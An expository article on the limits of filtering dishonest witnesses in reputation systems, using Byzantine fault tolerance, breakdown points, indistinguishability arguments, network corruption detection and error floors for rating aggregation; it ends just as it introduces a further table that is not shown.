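# How many lying witnesses can a reputation system withstand? Limits from Byzantine fault tolerance and robust statistics

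## What does it mean to bound the filtering of dishonest witnesses?

A reputation system collects reports about past dealings with a person, firm or program and uses them to advise people who have not dealt with it yet. Online marketplaces run the best-known ones. On eBay, buyers rate a seller after each transaction, and later buyers look at the ratings before they pay. These systems are vulnerable because a seller can get friends to praise it ("ballot stuffing") or criticize a competitor ("bad-mouthing"). Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, mentions three men who gave one another good ratings several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

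Designers of reputation systems use filters that try to discard false reports or reduce their influence. A bound on filtering is a proven limit on how well any filter could do against a given number of liars. To state one, you need to define what a filter is, what the liars can do and what counts as failure.

### The model

An *asker* must decide whether to deal with a stranger, the *target*. The asker does not know the target's success rate $p$ (for example, the fraction of orders it fills properly). Each of $n$ *witnesses* who have dealt with the target sends one report, and $f$ of them lie. The *corrupt share* is $\varepsilon = f/n$ and the *honest share* is $\alpha = 1 - \varepsilon$. Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* uses a similar setting, in which a "requesting agent" gathers testimonies about a "goal agent". It lets witnesses report only first-hand dealings,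 so that no rumour is counted twice.

An *aggregation rule* is any function that takes the reports and returns an estimate of $p$ or a yes-or-no decision. The definition is deliberately wide. An average qualifies, and so does the filter that Zhang describes for the Beta Reputation System (BRS), which scores a seller as $(P+1)/(P+N+2)$ from $P$ positive and $N$ negative ratings. The filter starts with all raters and computes the score. It then throws out every rater whose own ratings make that score look improbable, recomputes from whoever remains, and repeats until nobody else drops out. That is a fairly elaborate procedure, but the same reports always produce the same output, and the limits need nothing more than that. (For a rule that uses randomness, the same reports produce the same odds of each output.)

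Discounting schemes, which multiply each witness's ratings by a trust weight, also qualify if the weights come from the reports. Some systems instead set the weights by comparing each witness's ratings with the asker's own experience. That experience is *trusted evidence*, an extra input that no witness can alter, so a limit on rules that use only the reports does not apply to a rule that also uses trusted evidence.

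### Liars who know the rule

The standard assumption about lying witnesses comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a common plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Similarly, a *Byzantine witness* in a reputation system may report anything, knows the asker's rule, and may coordinate with the other liars.

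Researchers often assume even more powerful liars. *ProDiGy* (2025) concerns federated learning, in which many devices train one model by sending updates to a server. Its adversary also knows the honest devices' updates. But adversaries usually cannot predict random choices that have yet to be made. In *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026), where a supervisor assigns computation to unreliable workers, the adversary knows everything about the past and present but not the supervisor's future random choices. Similarly, if an asker picks its witnesses at random after the liars have committed themselves, the liars cannot predict which witnesses it will pick.

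The liars in Yu and Singh's experiments, by contrast, follow three patterns. One kind inverts its rating, so that a true 0.9 becomes 0.1. The other two inflate or deflate it by a fixed coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.25, an inflater turns a true 0.6 into 0.7. The asker lowers a witness's weight when its testimony doesn't match the outcome, and Yu and Singh use simulations to test how well that works. A witness who tells the truth for months and then lies about one expensive sale follows none of the three patterns.

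Zhang's experiment shows how much a trust model's score depends on the attack. It ran four published models against six attacks in a simulated market with twenty buyers and two big sellers, one honest and one not, over a hundred days. A score of 1 means that honest buyers always chose the honest big seller, and −1 means that they always chose the dishonest one. BRS scored 0.84 against six liars who lied constantly, but −0.48 against six who each opened a new account every day. Its filter rejected the honest buyers, who had built up long records, more readily than newcomers with a single rating each. TRAVOS, a discounting model, scored 0.98 against the same attack, but −1.00 when fourteen of the twenty buyers carried it out. None of the four models withstood all six attacks.

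Zhang then chained the models together to compute a trust weight for each witness, drop everyone below 0.5, and filter the rest. Three of the four chains scored 0.87 or better on every attack. These scores don't establish that the chains are secure, because none of the six attacks was designed to keep liars just above the 0.5 cut-off, as a liar who knew about it would try to do. In the fourth chain, liars who had behaved well at first ended up slightly above 0.5 anyway, and the score was −0.57.

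A simulation tests one rule against one attack, so it can show that the rule is not robust but cannot show that it is, since a different attack might succeed. A worst-case limit states that for *every* aggregation rule, *some* attack by $f$ liars forces at least a certain error. The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it also covers filters that nobody has invented yet. The matching guarantee gives one rule and shows that *no* attack by $f$ liars can force more than a certain error. If the two error bounds are equal, no other filter can improve on that rule's worst-case error in that setting.

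Simulation is still common, and *ByzFL* (2025) is a software toolkit for testing aggregation rules against simulated attacks. It is useful for finding rules that fail. The drawback of worst-case analysis is its pessimism. Real liars may be lazy or badly organised, and a rule that a perfect adversary could defeat might work for years. But where liars earn money by lying and can keep trying until something works, the pessimistic assumption seems safer.

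### Who chooses the liars

"Thirty per cent of the witnesses lie" can mean at least two things.

In Huber's contamination model, which dates from 1964, every report is an independent draw from the mixture

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)X + \varepsilon N,$$

where $X$ is the distribution of honest reports and $N$ is whatever the adversary likes. Each report is false with probability $\varepsilon$, and chance decides which ones. The number of liars therefore varies. With ten witnesses and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ there are three on average, but there are five or more about 15% of the time (by the binomial formula). With a thousand witnesses, the chance that half of them are liars is negligible.

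Alternatively, an adversary may choose which reports to corrupt. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this strong contamination: the adversary inspects $n$ honest reports, then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with anything at all, so it can choose the changes that do the most damage. For example, a seller might see which customers are unhappy and pay off only those.

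For example, suppose the true success rate is 0.5, each report is either good or bad, and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If the liars are chosen at random and all report "good", the expected share of good reports is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65$. If the adversary chooses the liars, it picks only witnesses who would have reported "bad", and the share rises to 0.80.

The extra 0.15 comes from the adversary's power to suppress honest reports, not from having seen them. Huber's adversary is weaker in two ways: it acts without seeing the reports, and it can add false reports but cannot suppress chosen honest ones. A blind adversary that could suppress bad reports would also reach 0.80 on average. Statisticians call an adversary *oblivious* if it must commit before the sample exists and *adaptive* if it sees the sample first. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues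 (2021) showed that this distinction largely does not matter in some important cases.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, then settled the question for every type of corruption. The asker collects a larger sample and runs the rule on a random part of it. Against an adaptive adversary, this performs about as well as the original rule did against an oblivious one. In their bound, the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a rule that needs ten reports might now need ten thousand or more, which makes the method little help to someone with only ten witnesses.

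Reputation systems often mix the two models. If an asker draws witnesses at random from a large crowd, the number of liars it gets is random, but those liars may still coordinate their lies. In *Supervised Distributed Computing*, each worker drawn is adversarial with probability at most $\beta$, and a single adversary coordinates all the adversarial workers. Papers also use the models' names loosely, so it helps to check their definitions. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), for example, applies Huber's name to arbitrary corruption of a fixed fraction of the inputs.

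### The breakdown point

The oldest measure of how much corruption a rule can take is the *breakdown point*. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace it to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber (1983), among others. Take a list $x$ of $n$ honest reports and let an adversary alter at most $k$ of them, which gives a list $y$. For a rule $T$, the breakdown point is

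$$\frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{k : \sup_{y}\,|T(x)-T(y)| = \infty\Big\},$$

which is the smallest corrupt share that can push the output arbitrarily far from where the honest reports had put it.

Suppose ten witnesses rate a target from 0 to 100, and their honest ratings are 56, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64. Three obvious ways to combine them are the *mean*, the *trimmed mean* and the *median*. The trimmed mean used here drops the two lowest and two highest ratings and averages the other six. The median of ten ratings is halfway between the fifth and sixth in sorted order. All three methods give 60. Now suppose the adversary replaces the lowest one, three or five ratings, first with 100 and then, on a form that accepts any number, with 1,000.

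| Ratings replaced | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| One, by 100 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| One, by 1,000 | 154.4 | 60.8 | 60.5 |
| Three, by 100 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| Three, by 1,000 | 342.9 | 218.3 | 62.5 |
| Five, by 100 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Five, by 1,000 | 531.0 | 531.5 | 532.0 |

One liar can move the mean anywhere, so its breakdown point is 1/10. The trimmed mean discards up to two absurd ratings at either end and fails at the third, so its breakdown point is 3/10. The median fails at the fifth liar, when one of its two middle values becomes a lie, so its breakdown point is 5/10. Trimming more from each end would move the trimmed mean closer to the median. Davies and Gather show that one half is in effect the highest possible breakdown point for any rule that shifts along with its data (adding 5 to every rating raises the output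 by 5).

The definition is an imperfect fit for reputation systems because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If the asker throws out impossible ratings, the estimate cannot move "arbitrarily far", so no sensible rule ever breaks down. Davies and Gather note that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable when the range is known in advance. A rule that ignores every witness and always answers 50 also has a breakdown point of 1, so a high breakdown point does not by itself make a rule useful.

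For bounded ratings, it is more informative to ask how far $f$ liars can move a rule's output than how many liars it takes to break the rule. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives a general definition under which a rule breaks down once liars can drive its output to the edge of the permitted range. By that definition, the median of the ten ratings breaks down at six liars and the mean only at ten, even though the mean did worse with one liar and with three. A particularly informative measure is the *error floor*, which is the error liars can force however many witnesses the asker consults.

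### Three different guarantees

The fields that study lying witnesses have different goals. In research on trust systems, the goal is a sound decision. Zhang's score counts how often honest buyers went to the honest seller, so a badly wrong estimate does not lower the score as long as the better seller still ranks higher. In fault-tolerant computing, the goal is agreement between machines. Lamport and colleagues require above all that the loyal generals adopt the same plan. With unsigned messages, this takes more than two-thirds loyal generals, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. They also require that a few traitors cannot bring about a bad plan, but they decline to define "bad" and instead rely on a robust way of combining reports, such as a majority vote. An asker who reads all the reports alone has nobody to agree with, so the two-thirds requirement does not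 automatically apply. In robust statistics, the goal is an accurate estimate, and Diakonikolas and Kane measure success by the distance between the estimate and the truth. An accurate estimate usually leads to a sound decision, unless the target is close to the asker's threshold. When three witnesses replaced their ratings with 100, an asker who deals only with targets that score 70 or more would have accepted a target worth 60 if it had used the mean (72.9). The median (62.5) was also wrong, but not by enough to change the decision.

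## Why can no filter guarantee the truth once half the witnesses lie?

Suppose an asker consults ten witnesses about a target. Witnesses 1 to 5 report a success rate of 0.9, and witnesses 6 to 10 report 0.2. For simplicity, assume that honest witnesses always report the true rate.

The true rate could be 0.9, with witnesses 6 to 10 lying to hurt the target, or 0.2, with witnesses 1 to 5 lying to help it. The asker receives the same ten numbers in both cases, and an aggregation rule is a function of those numbers, so it returns the same estimate. Because the two rates are 0.7 apart, that estimate must be off by at least 0.35 in one of the cases. An estimate of 0.55 keeps the worst error to 0.35, and any other estimate has a larger one. A yes-or-no decision has the same problem. An asker who deals only with targets that succeed at least 70% of the time will either reject the target when its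 rate is 0.9 or accept it when its rate is 0.2.

This is an *indistinguishability argument*, a proof that two different truths can produce identical reports, so no rule is right in both cases. Choosing at random does not help. An asker who accepts the target with probability $q$ errs with probability $1-q$ when the true rate is 0.9 and with probability $q$ when it is 0.2. One of these is at least 1/2, so no rule has a lower worst-case error than a coin toss.

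The liars don't need to know the rule. They only have to behave as honest witnesses would if the truth were different. They can also imitate the small differences between honest reports. If each honest witness has seen twenty orders, a liar can simulate twenty orders from a target with a rate of 0.2 and report the result. Long, detailed reviews don't help if liars can invent the details. A receipt that the asker can check for itself would help, but that is trusted evidence.

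An asker might also know that most sellers are good and so bet on 0.9. That may well be sensible, but the bet is wrong whenever five witnesses lie for a bad seller.

With only four liars, the other six witnesses all report the true rate in this idealised setting, so the median equals the true rate whatever the liars report. With more than five liars, the asker is no better off than with five, and the liars can now split into several camps that each report a different rate. At best, the asker can then get a short list of answers that includes the right one.

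### The same limit in robust statistics

Statisticians reached one half by a different route. They call a rule $T$ *translation-equivariant* if it shifts along with its data, as the mean and the median do. Davies and Gather show that the breakdown point of any such rule, for $n$ reports, is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor\frac{n+1}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 5/10 for ten witnesses and 6/11 for eleven.

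Let $x$ be any list of ten honest reports and $\lambda$ a large number. If witnesses 6 to 10 lie, they can add $\lambda$ to their reports, which gives a list $y$. If witnesses 1 to 5 lie, they can subtract $\lambda$ from theirs, which gives a list $z$. Then $y$ is $z$ with $\lambda$ added to every report, so $T(y) = T(z) + \lambda$. The two outputs are $\lambda$ apart, so at least one of them is $\lambda/2$ or more away from $T(x)$. Since the liars can make $\lambda$ as large as they like, five liars are enough to break the rule. With eleven witnesses, one group has six members and the other has five, so six liars are always enough.

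A rule could separate the two groups by some small difference between them. Davies and Gather give a sample of six values in which three are exact copies of the other three, shifted by $\lambda$. Every translation-equivariant rule breaks down on that sample as $\lambda$ grows. If one value changes by 0.01, some of these rules no longer break down, because they can use that difference to pick out the honest group. This is not much use against Byzantine witnesses, who know the rule and would build the same difference into their own reports.

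The failure at one half is also sudden. In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Davies and Gather (2005) took twenty values from a standard normal distribution and tried to move their median to 100 by altering one value at a time. After nine alterations the median was still about zero, but the tenth moved it to about 100.

### Ratings that cannot go to infinity

The proof above requires $\lambda$ to grow without limit, which is impossible if every rating must lie between 0 and 1. The classical definition of breakdown therefore has to change, and statisticians disagree about how.

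One option is to name the values that count as a breakdown. Davies and Gather do this in their rejoinder, in reply to an objection about bounded scales from a discussant, Tyler. They pick a forbidden value and give each possible estimate a score, which is 1 divided by its ordinary distance from that value. The new distance between two estimates is the difference between their scores. It goes to infinity as one estimate approaches the forbidden value, so the old definition of breakdown works again. For a success rate, the obvious forbidden values are 0 and 1. But liars who raise a bad seller from 0.2 to 0.9 have not caused a breakdown under this definition, even though buyers still lose their money. Davies and Gather say that whether such a definition is sensible depends on the case.

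Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, propose that an estimator has broken down when it no longer gives useful information about the honest data. Under this definition, the rule that always answers 50 has a breakdown point of 0, rather than the 1 it has under the classical definition. Davies and Gather object that the size of the error matters too. They imagine a law that makes German insurers assume that every man lives to 75. The insurers could cope with that, but a fixed value of 65 would ruin them, although both numbers are equally uninformative.

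The most convenient definition for reputation systems is probably the one in *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026). The user chooses how large an error counts as failure, and the breakdown point is the share of corrupt data needed to cause it. Suppose an error of 10 points counts as failure for the ten ratings from 56 to 64 used earlier, on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean fails at two liars, who replace the two highest ratings with 0 and pull it down by 12.7 points. The trimmed mean fails at three and the median at five. One would expect this order, but the edge-of-the-range definition gives a different one.

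When half the witnesses may be lying, the indistinguishability argument gives an exact result on a bounded scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, and five witnesses report 1 while five report 0. The truth could be either value, so any estimate could be wrong by at least 0.5. But a rule that ignores the witnesses and always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. In the worst case, then, consulting ten witnesses of whom five may be lying is no better than ignoring them all.

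When yes-or-no verdicts split evenly, there is no middle value to choose. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, analyse a similar problem for compass directions. If half of the reports point north and half point south, turning every report by 180 degrees leaves the list unchanged, so the rule must give the same answer as before. But the answer should also turn by 180 degrees, and no direction can do both. They derive an upper limit of 1/2 from this symmetry. The same reasoning applies to five votes for "trust" and five for "avoid" if the rule treats the two options alike and ignores who cast each vote. An asker can break the tie by giving one witness a casting vote, but must then decide whom to favour.

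### Which honest witnesses can a rule protect?

The indistinguishability argument doesn't depend on distances between answers, so it also works for categories such as "late", "damaged" and "never arrived", which need not have any order or magnitude (Welz, 2024, *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data*). In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun (2024) turn the argument into a general theorem about decisions.

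In their model, each witness names one of several options, exactly one of which is correct, and a rule picks an option based on these reports. Honest witnesses name the correct option. The others know the rule and may name any option. The *honest set*, which Wang and colleagues call a realisation, is the set of witnesses who are honest. A rule is *safe* for an honest set $H$ if it returns the correct option whenever the members of $H$ are honest, whichever option is correct and whatever the other witnesses report. The asker doesn't know the honest set, so it wants a rule that is safe for many possible honest sets.

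The theorem is that a rule can be safe for every set in a family if and only if every two sets in it share at least one witness. Mathematicians call such a family an *intersecting family*.

The condition is necessary because no rule can be safe for both $H_1$ and $H_2$ if they have no witness in common. Suppose everyone in $H_1$ reports A and everyone in $H_2$ reports B. A safe rule must return A if $H_1$ is the honest set and A is correct, and B if $H_2$ is the honest set and B is correct. The reports are the same in both cases, so no rule can do both.

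The condition is also sufficient. A rule is safe for the whole family if it finds a set in the family whose members all report the same option and returns that option. The honest set is unanimous, so the rule always finds at least one such set. Any other unanimous set in the family shares a witness with the honest set, and that witness made only one report, so both sets report the same option.

The one-half limit follows from the theorem. If any $f$ of the $n$ witnesses might be liars, the family must include every set of $n-f$ witnesses. Any two of these sets overlap exactly when $2(n-f) > n$, that is, when fewer than half of the witnesses lie.

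Majority rule is the natural choice for this family. With ten witnesses, it is safe for all 386 honest sets of six or more, since any two groups of six must share at least two members. If witness 1 breaks ties, the rule is also safe for the 126 sets of five that include witness 1, for a total of 512. No rule can be safe for more, because the 1,024 possible honest sets form 512 pairs, each consisting of a set and the witnesses outside it, and a rule can be safe for at most one set in each pair.

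"Always believe witness 1" also reaches 512, because its family consists of every set that contains witness 1, and any two of those sets share that witness. The rule works even if the other nine witnesses all lie, but it fails if witness 1 is the only liar. A rule can therefore work against a lying majority in some configurations, but for each of them it fails when the liars and truth-tellers swap places.

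Which family is better depends on what the asker knows about the witnesses. Suppose the ten witnesses are independently honest, witness 1 with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Believing witness 1 gives the right answer at least 95% of the time, while the majority rule with a casting vote guarantees only about 88% (by the binomial formula). Wang and colleagues propose a rule that uses such probabilities to choose whom to believe, called Most Probable Realisation. The asker has to learn the probabilities from another source, because the theorem still applies to any procedure that estimates them from the ten reports alone.

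Believing the opposite of what a known liar says works only if he lies every time, like the liars in Yu and Singh's simulations. Wang and colleagues show why it fails against a liar who sometimes tells the truth. Suppose that A is correct, one witness truthfully reports A, a second falsely reports B, and a third, also a liar, has yet to report. The third witness reports B if the asker's rule follows him and A if it inverts his report, so either way the rule counts him as support for B.

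### Can witnesses expose one another?

So far the witnesses have reported only on the target, but they might also know something about one another that an asker could collect. The standard model for this comes from hardware. In 1967 Preparata, Metze and Chien described a computer whose components test one another. A working component always reports the correct test result, and a faulty one may report anything. Engineers try to work out from the results which components are faulty.

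*Corruption Detection on Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2018) applies the model to corruption among agents who audit each other, such as government agencies, banks or hospitals. In a reputation system, the agents are witnesses, and the network links any two who audit each other. Each witness says whether its neighbours are honest. Honest witnesses are always right about this, and liars may say anything and coordinate.

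*The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026) states that audits can distinguish two candidate sets of liars, $F_1$ and $F_2$, exactly when some witness outside both sets audits a witness who belongs to only one of them. The auditing witness is honest whichever set is the true one. This condition is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, which requires a witness outside both sets but no particular audit.

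If five of ten witnesses may be liars, and each half vouches for its own members and denounces the other half, the liars could be witnesses 1 to 5 or witnesses 6 to 10. Audits cannot settle which, because they are also reports and liars can fake them just as easily. Every witness is a liar under one of the two theories, so none is certain to be honest. Alon and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can identify even one honest witness with certainty unless honest witnesses outnumber liars.

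One honest witness beyond half is enough to identify all the honest witnesses if everyone can audit everyone. Alon and colleagues mention a puzzle about a factory with 100 machines that test one another. If exactly 51 of them work, the tests can identify all 51. If only 50 work, the faulty machines can report each other as working and the working ones as faulty, which makes it impossible to identify even one working machine.

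However, auditing everyone takes a lot of work. If there may be $t$ liars, catching all of them requires at least $t$ auditors for each witness. With fewer, all of a witness's auditors might be liars, and the remaining witnesses would have no evidence about that witness. With 1,000 witnesses and up to 100 liars, that comes to at least 100,000 audits.

Alon and colleagues showed that far fewer audits are enough if the asker only wants to classify almost everyone. Their algorithm keeps only the links between neighbours who vouch for each other. Two witnesses with such a link must be both honest or both liars, because an honest witness would not vouch for a liar. The same is therefore true of everyone in a group connected by these links. If the largest group contains more than half of all the witnesses, and the asker knows that most witnesses are honest, the asker can conclude that everyone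 in that group is honest and believe what they say about their neighbours.

It is hard to ensure that such a group exists. Liars placed between honest witnesses can split the honest majority into groups too small to be certain of. Networks called *expanders* resist this because every small group has many links leading out of it. Alon and colleagues require two properties, for a small number $\delta$. Any set of at most $2\delta n$ witnesses must have more neighbours outside it than it has members, and there must be a link between any two sets if one has at least $\delta n$ members and the other at least $n/4$. A random network in which everyone has the same, sufficiently large number of neighbours has both properties. That number depends on $\delta$ but not on $n$, so the total number of audits grows in proportion to $n$. If the honest share exceeds $1/2+\delta$, the algorithm correctly classifies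 all but a fraction $\delta$ of the witnesses, in time proportional to the size of the network.

On a badly connected network, even 99% honest witnesses may not be enough. For example, 40,000 witnesses could form a ring in which each audits the two beside it. If every 200th witness is a liar who denounces both neighbours, these 200 liars cut the ring into 200 stretches of 199 witnesses. If one whole stretch also consists of liars, they can vouch for each other and denounce the liars at either end, exactly as an honest stretch would. The total is then 399 liars, slightly under 1%, but any of the 200 stretches might be the corrupt one, so the asker can't be sure that any particular witness is honest.

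This result is less serious than it sounds, because it concerns certainty. An asker who picked a witness at random from the ring would get an honest one more than 99% of the time, which would be good enough for most purposes in a reputation system. The shape of the network matters a great deal when an asker needs proof that a particular witness is honest.

There is also a computational limit when the honest share is close to one half. With an honest majority of just one, the reports on an expander still contain enough information to classify almost everyone. But the witnesses may include two groups of nearly half each that denounce one another, and small leftover groups that determine which side has the majority. To find out which large group is honest, the asker has to work out which leftover groups could be honest together. Alon and colleagues prove that, in general, it is NP-hard to tell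 whether the reports allow an honest set slightly larger than half or only sets slightly smaller than half, so no fast method exists for all cases unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In practice this matters only for large networks where the honest share is very close to one half. For twenty witnesses, a computer could try every combination.

### How many liars does it take to hide everyone?

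Few reputation systems can choose who audits whom, so it is useful to know how many liars an existing network can withstand. Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2019), in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*, define the *critical number* $m(G)$ of a network $G$ as the smallest number of liars who can prevent the asker from identifying a single honest witness. If everyone audits everyone, the critical number is half of the witnesses. In a star, one central witness audits all the others, and they audit only the centre. Its critical number is 2 if there are at least five witnesses. The two liars are the central witness and one outer witness. The central witness denounces all the others and they all denounce the central witness, so the asker cannot tell which outer witness is the second liar.

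For other networks they bound the critical number by asking how easily the network falls apart. Let $S(k)$ be the smallest number of witnesses whose removal leaves only pieces of at most $k$ members. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min_k\,\big(S(k)+k\big)\;\le\; m(G)\;\le\;\min_k\,\big(S(k)+k\big).$$

The upper bound comes from the attack on the ring, in which the attacker corrupts the $S(k)$ witnesses whose removal splits the network, plus everyone in one of the resulting pieces. For the ring of 40,000, the smallest such attack corrupts 399 witnesses, so the critical number is between 200 and 399.

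The asker finds two neighbours who do not both vouch for each other and removes them both. The asker repeats this until only mutual vouching remains, then trusts the largest connected group. Jin and colleagues prove that this always works if there are at most $m(G)/2$ liars, and the asker does not need to know the number of liars or $m(G)$.

Two honest neighbours would have vouched for each other, so every removed pair contains at least one liar. Suppose the asker removes $i$ pairs and the largest remaining group has $k$ members. Removing these $2i$ witnesses leaves groups of at most $k$ members, so $m(G) \le 2i + k$ by the upper bound. At most $m(G)/2 - i \le k/2$ liars remain, which is too few to fill the largest group. Since the members of that group are all of one type, they must be honest. On the ring, this method is certain to work against 100 liars.

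Planning is harder for the liars. Jin and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can find, on every network, a set of positions that hides all the honest witnesses and is within a constant factor of the smallest such set. This result assumes the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about how hard it is to find small groups with few links to the outside. The paper's title presents this asymmetry optimistically, but the asymmetry gives only weak protection. A fast algorithm does exist for liars who can fill more positions than the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. The hardness result also concerns the worst networks, and it is easy to see where to cut a simple one such as a ring or a star. Jin and colleagues concede that realistic networks may have very low critical numbers, and give the example of a corrupt trio of "President", "Congress"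 and "Houses" that nobody outside can audit.

### What if honest auditors make mistakes?

All of these algorithms assume that an honest witness is never wrong about its neighbours. That is plausible for a circuit running a fixed test on another circuit, but much less so for a buyer judging whether another buyer's review is sincere. Jin and colleagues say the assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, and give this as one reason why real corruption is so hard to identify.

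Linking witnesses who vouch for each other is very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 witnesses, each with 20 neighbours, and 400 of them, placed at random, are liars who vouch for everybody. About 4,800 of the 10,000 pairs of neighbours then consist of an honest witness and a liar. If honest witnesses wrongly vouch for a liar 1% of the time, about 48 of those pairs will be linked. One such link is enough to merge an honest group with a corrupt one. With 48, the largest group will contain nearly everyone, and the asker will certify nearly all 400 liars as honest.

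*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) mentions work by Camargo and others in which correct components can make mistakes when they test. Certainty is then no longer a reasonable goal. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) notes that worst-case conditions for finding faults become too strict when every test outcome has some chance of occurring, so it instead considers how many faults a method misidentifies. Alon and colleagues similarly asked when most agents in a corruption problem can be classified correctly, with high probability, if each honest report is independently wrong with some small probability. Alweiss studies that question in *Noisy Corruption Detection* (2019).

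Rare, independent mistakes probably break the simple algorithm without making the task impossible. In the example, honest witnesses vouch for a liar 1% of the time. If they vouch for each other 99% of the time, a method based on the overall pattern instead of single links could exploit the large difference.

Mistakes with a common cause are a more serious problem. Suppose a seller serves five buyers well and five badly, and all ten report honestly. Each buyer knows only its own experience, so it concludes that the five who disagree with it are lying. The ten reports and all the audits then look exactly as they would if five buyers were liars.

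## How much damage can a minority of liars still do?

The median is exactly right when most witnesses report the true success rate, but real witnesses rarely agree that closely. Buyers report what happened to their own orders, and even a good seller disappoints some of them, so false reports can pass for honest differences. A good rule limits the damage a minority of liars can do, but it cannot eliminate it, however many witnesses the asker consults.

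Suppose 1,000 witnesses have each placed one order with a seller. 200 of them, chosen at random, are liars, and 600 of the 1,000 report a good order. If all the liars praised the seller, then 400 of the 800 honest witnesses had a good order, and the seller's success rate is about 0.5. If all the liars complained, then 600 of the 800 had a good order, and the rate is about 0.75. The rate could also be anywhere in between. A buyer who wants a rate of at least 0.7 therefore can't tell whether to buy, and a million witnesses in the same proportions would give the same range.

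In general, if the true rate is $p$, liars can put the share of good reports anywhere between $(1-\varepsilon)p$ and $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon$. Two rates $p_1 < p_2$ can therefore produce the same reports when $(1-\varepsilon)p_2 \le (1-\varepsilon)p_1+\varepsilon$, which means

$$p_2-p_1\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Any estimate must be off by at least half of the widest such gap for one of the two rates, so the worst-case error is at least $\varepsilon/(2(1-\varepsilon))$.

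One simple rule reaches this floor. If a share $s$ of the reports are good, the rule returns the middle of the possible range, $(s-\varepsilon/2)/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.625 in the example. Apart from sampling error, it is never wrong by more than the floor, so no other filter has a smaller worst-case error. The asker must know $\varepsilon$ to use it. The plain average can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon$, and the median is useless here because the median of yes-or-no reports is almost always 0 or 1.

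An adversary who chooses which reports to replace can move the share of good reports by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Two true rates up to $2\varepsilon$ apart can therefore produce the same reports, which raises the minimum worst-case error to $\varepsilon$. The plain average does as well as any filter against this adversary, because the adversary can move it by at most $\varepsilon$.

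| Corrupt share | Widest gap (chance picks the liars) | Error floor (chance picks the liars) | Error floor (adversary picks the liars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.214 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When half the witnesses lie, the floor equals the worst error of an asker who ignores every witness and answers 0.5. When fewer than half lie, the damage depends on how close the seller is to the asker's threshold. With 10% liars chosen at random, an asker with a threshold of 0.7 and many witnesses will correctly judge any seller above 0.756 or below 0.644. With 40% liars, the estimate for a perfect seller can be as low as 0.667, so the same asker might reject a seller who never fails.

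Extra witnesses stop helping quite early. With 10% liars, the typical sampling error falls below the floor at about 90 witnesses.

### Ratings on a longer scale

The same reasoning works for any kind of report. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) uses it to construct pairs of cases that nobody can tell apart. Let $\Delta$ be the *total variation distance* between the distributions of honest reports about two targets, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single yes-or-no report, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two success rates.

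For the two cases to look the same, every possible report must appear at least as often as the honest witnesses alone would produce it in either case. These minimum frequencies add up to $(1-\varepsilon)(1+\Delta)$. The liars can fill in the rest exactly when this total is at most 1, which means $\Delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

Now suppose that honest ratings follow a normal distribution around the target's true quality, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the true qualities of two targets are $2b$ apart, then $\Delta = 2\Phi(b/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ gives the error floor

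$$b=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The median reaches this floor too. Its error is largest when all the liars give very high ratings. Half of all ratings then lie below the median, and those are all honest, so the median's error $b$ satisfies $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b/\sigma)=1/2$, which gives the same formula. With many witnesses and normally distributed honest ratings, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

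If the adversary picks which ratings to replace, it replaces the lowest honest ones with very high ones. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) proves a bound that covers this case, under which the median can go no higher than the honest ratings' $1/2+\varepsilon$ quantile, apart from sampling error. The next table gives both errors in standard deviations and in points on a scale where $\sigma$ is 15.

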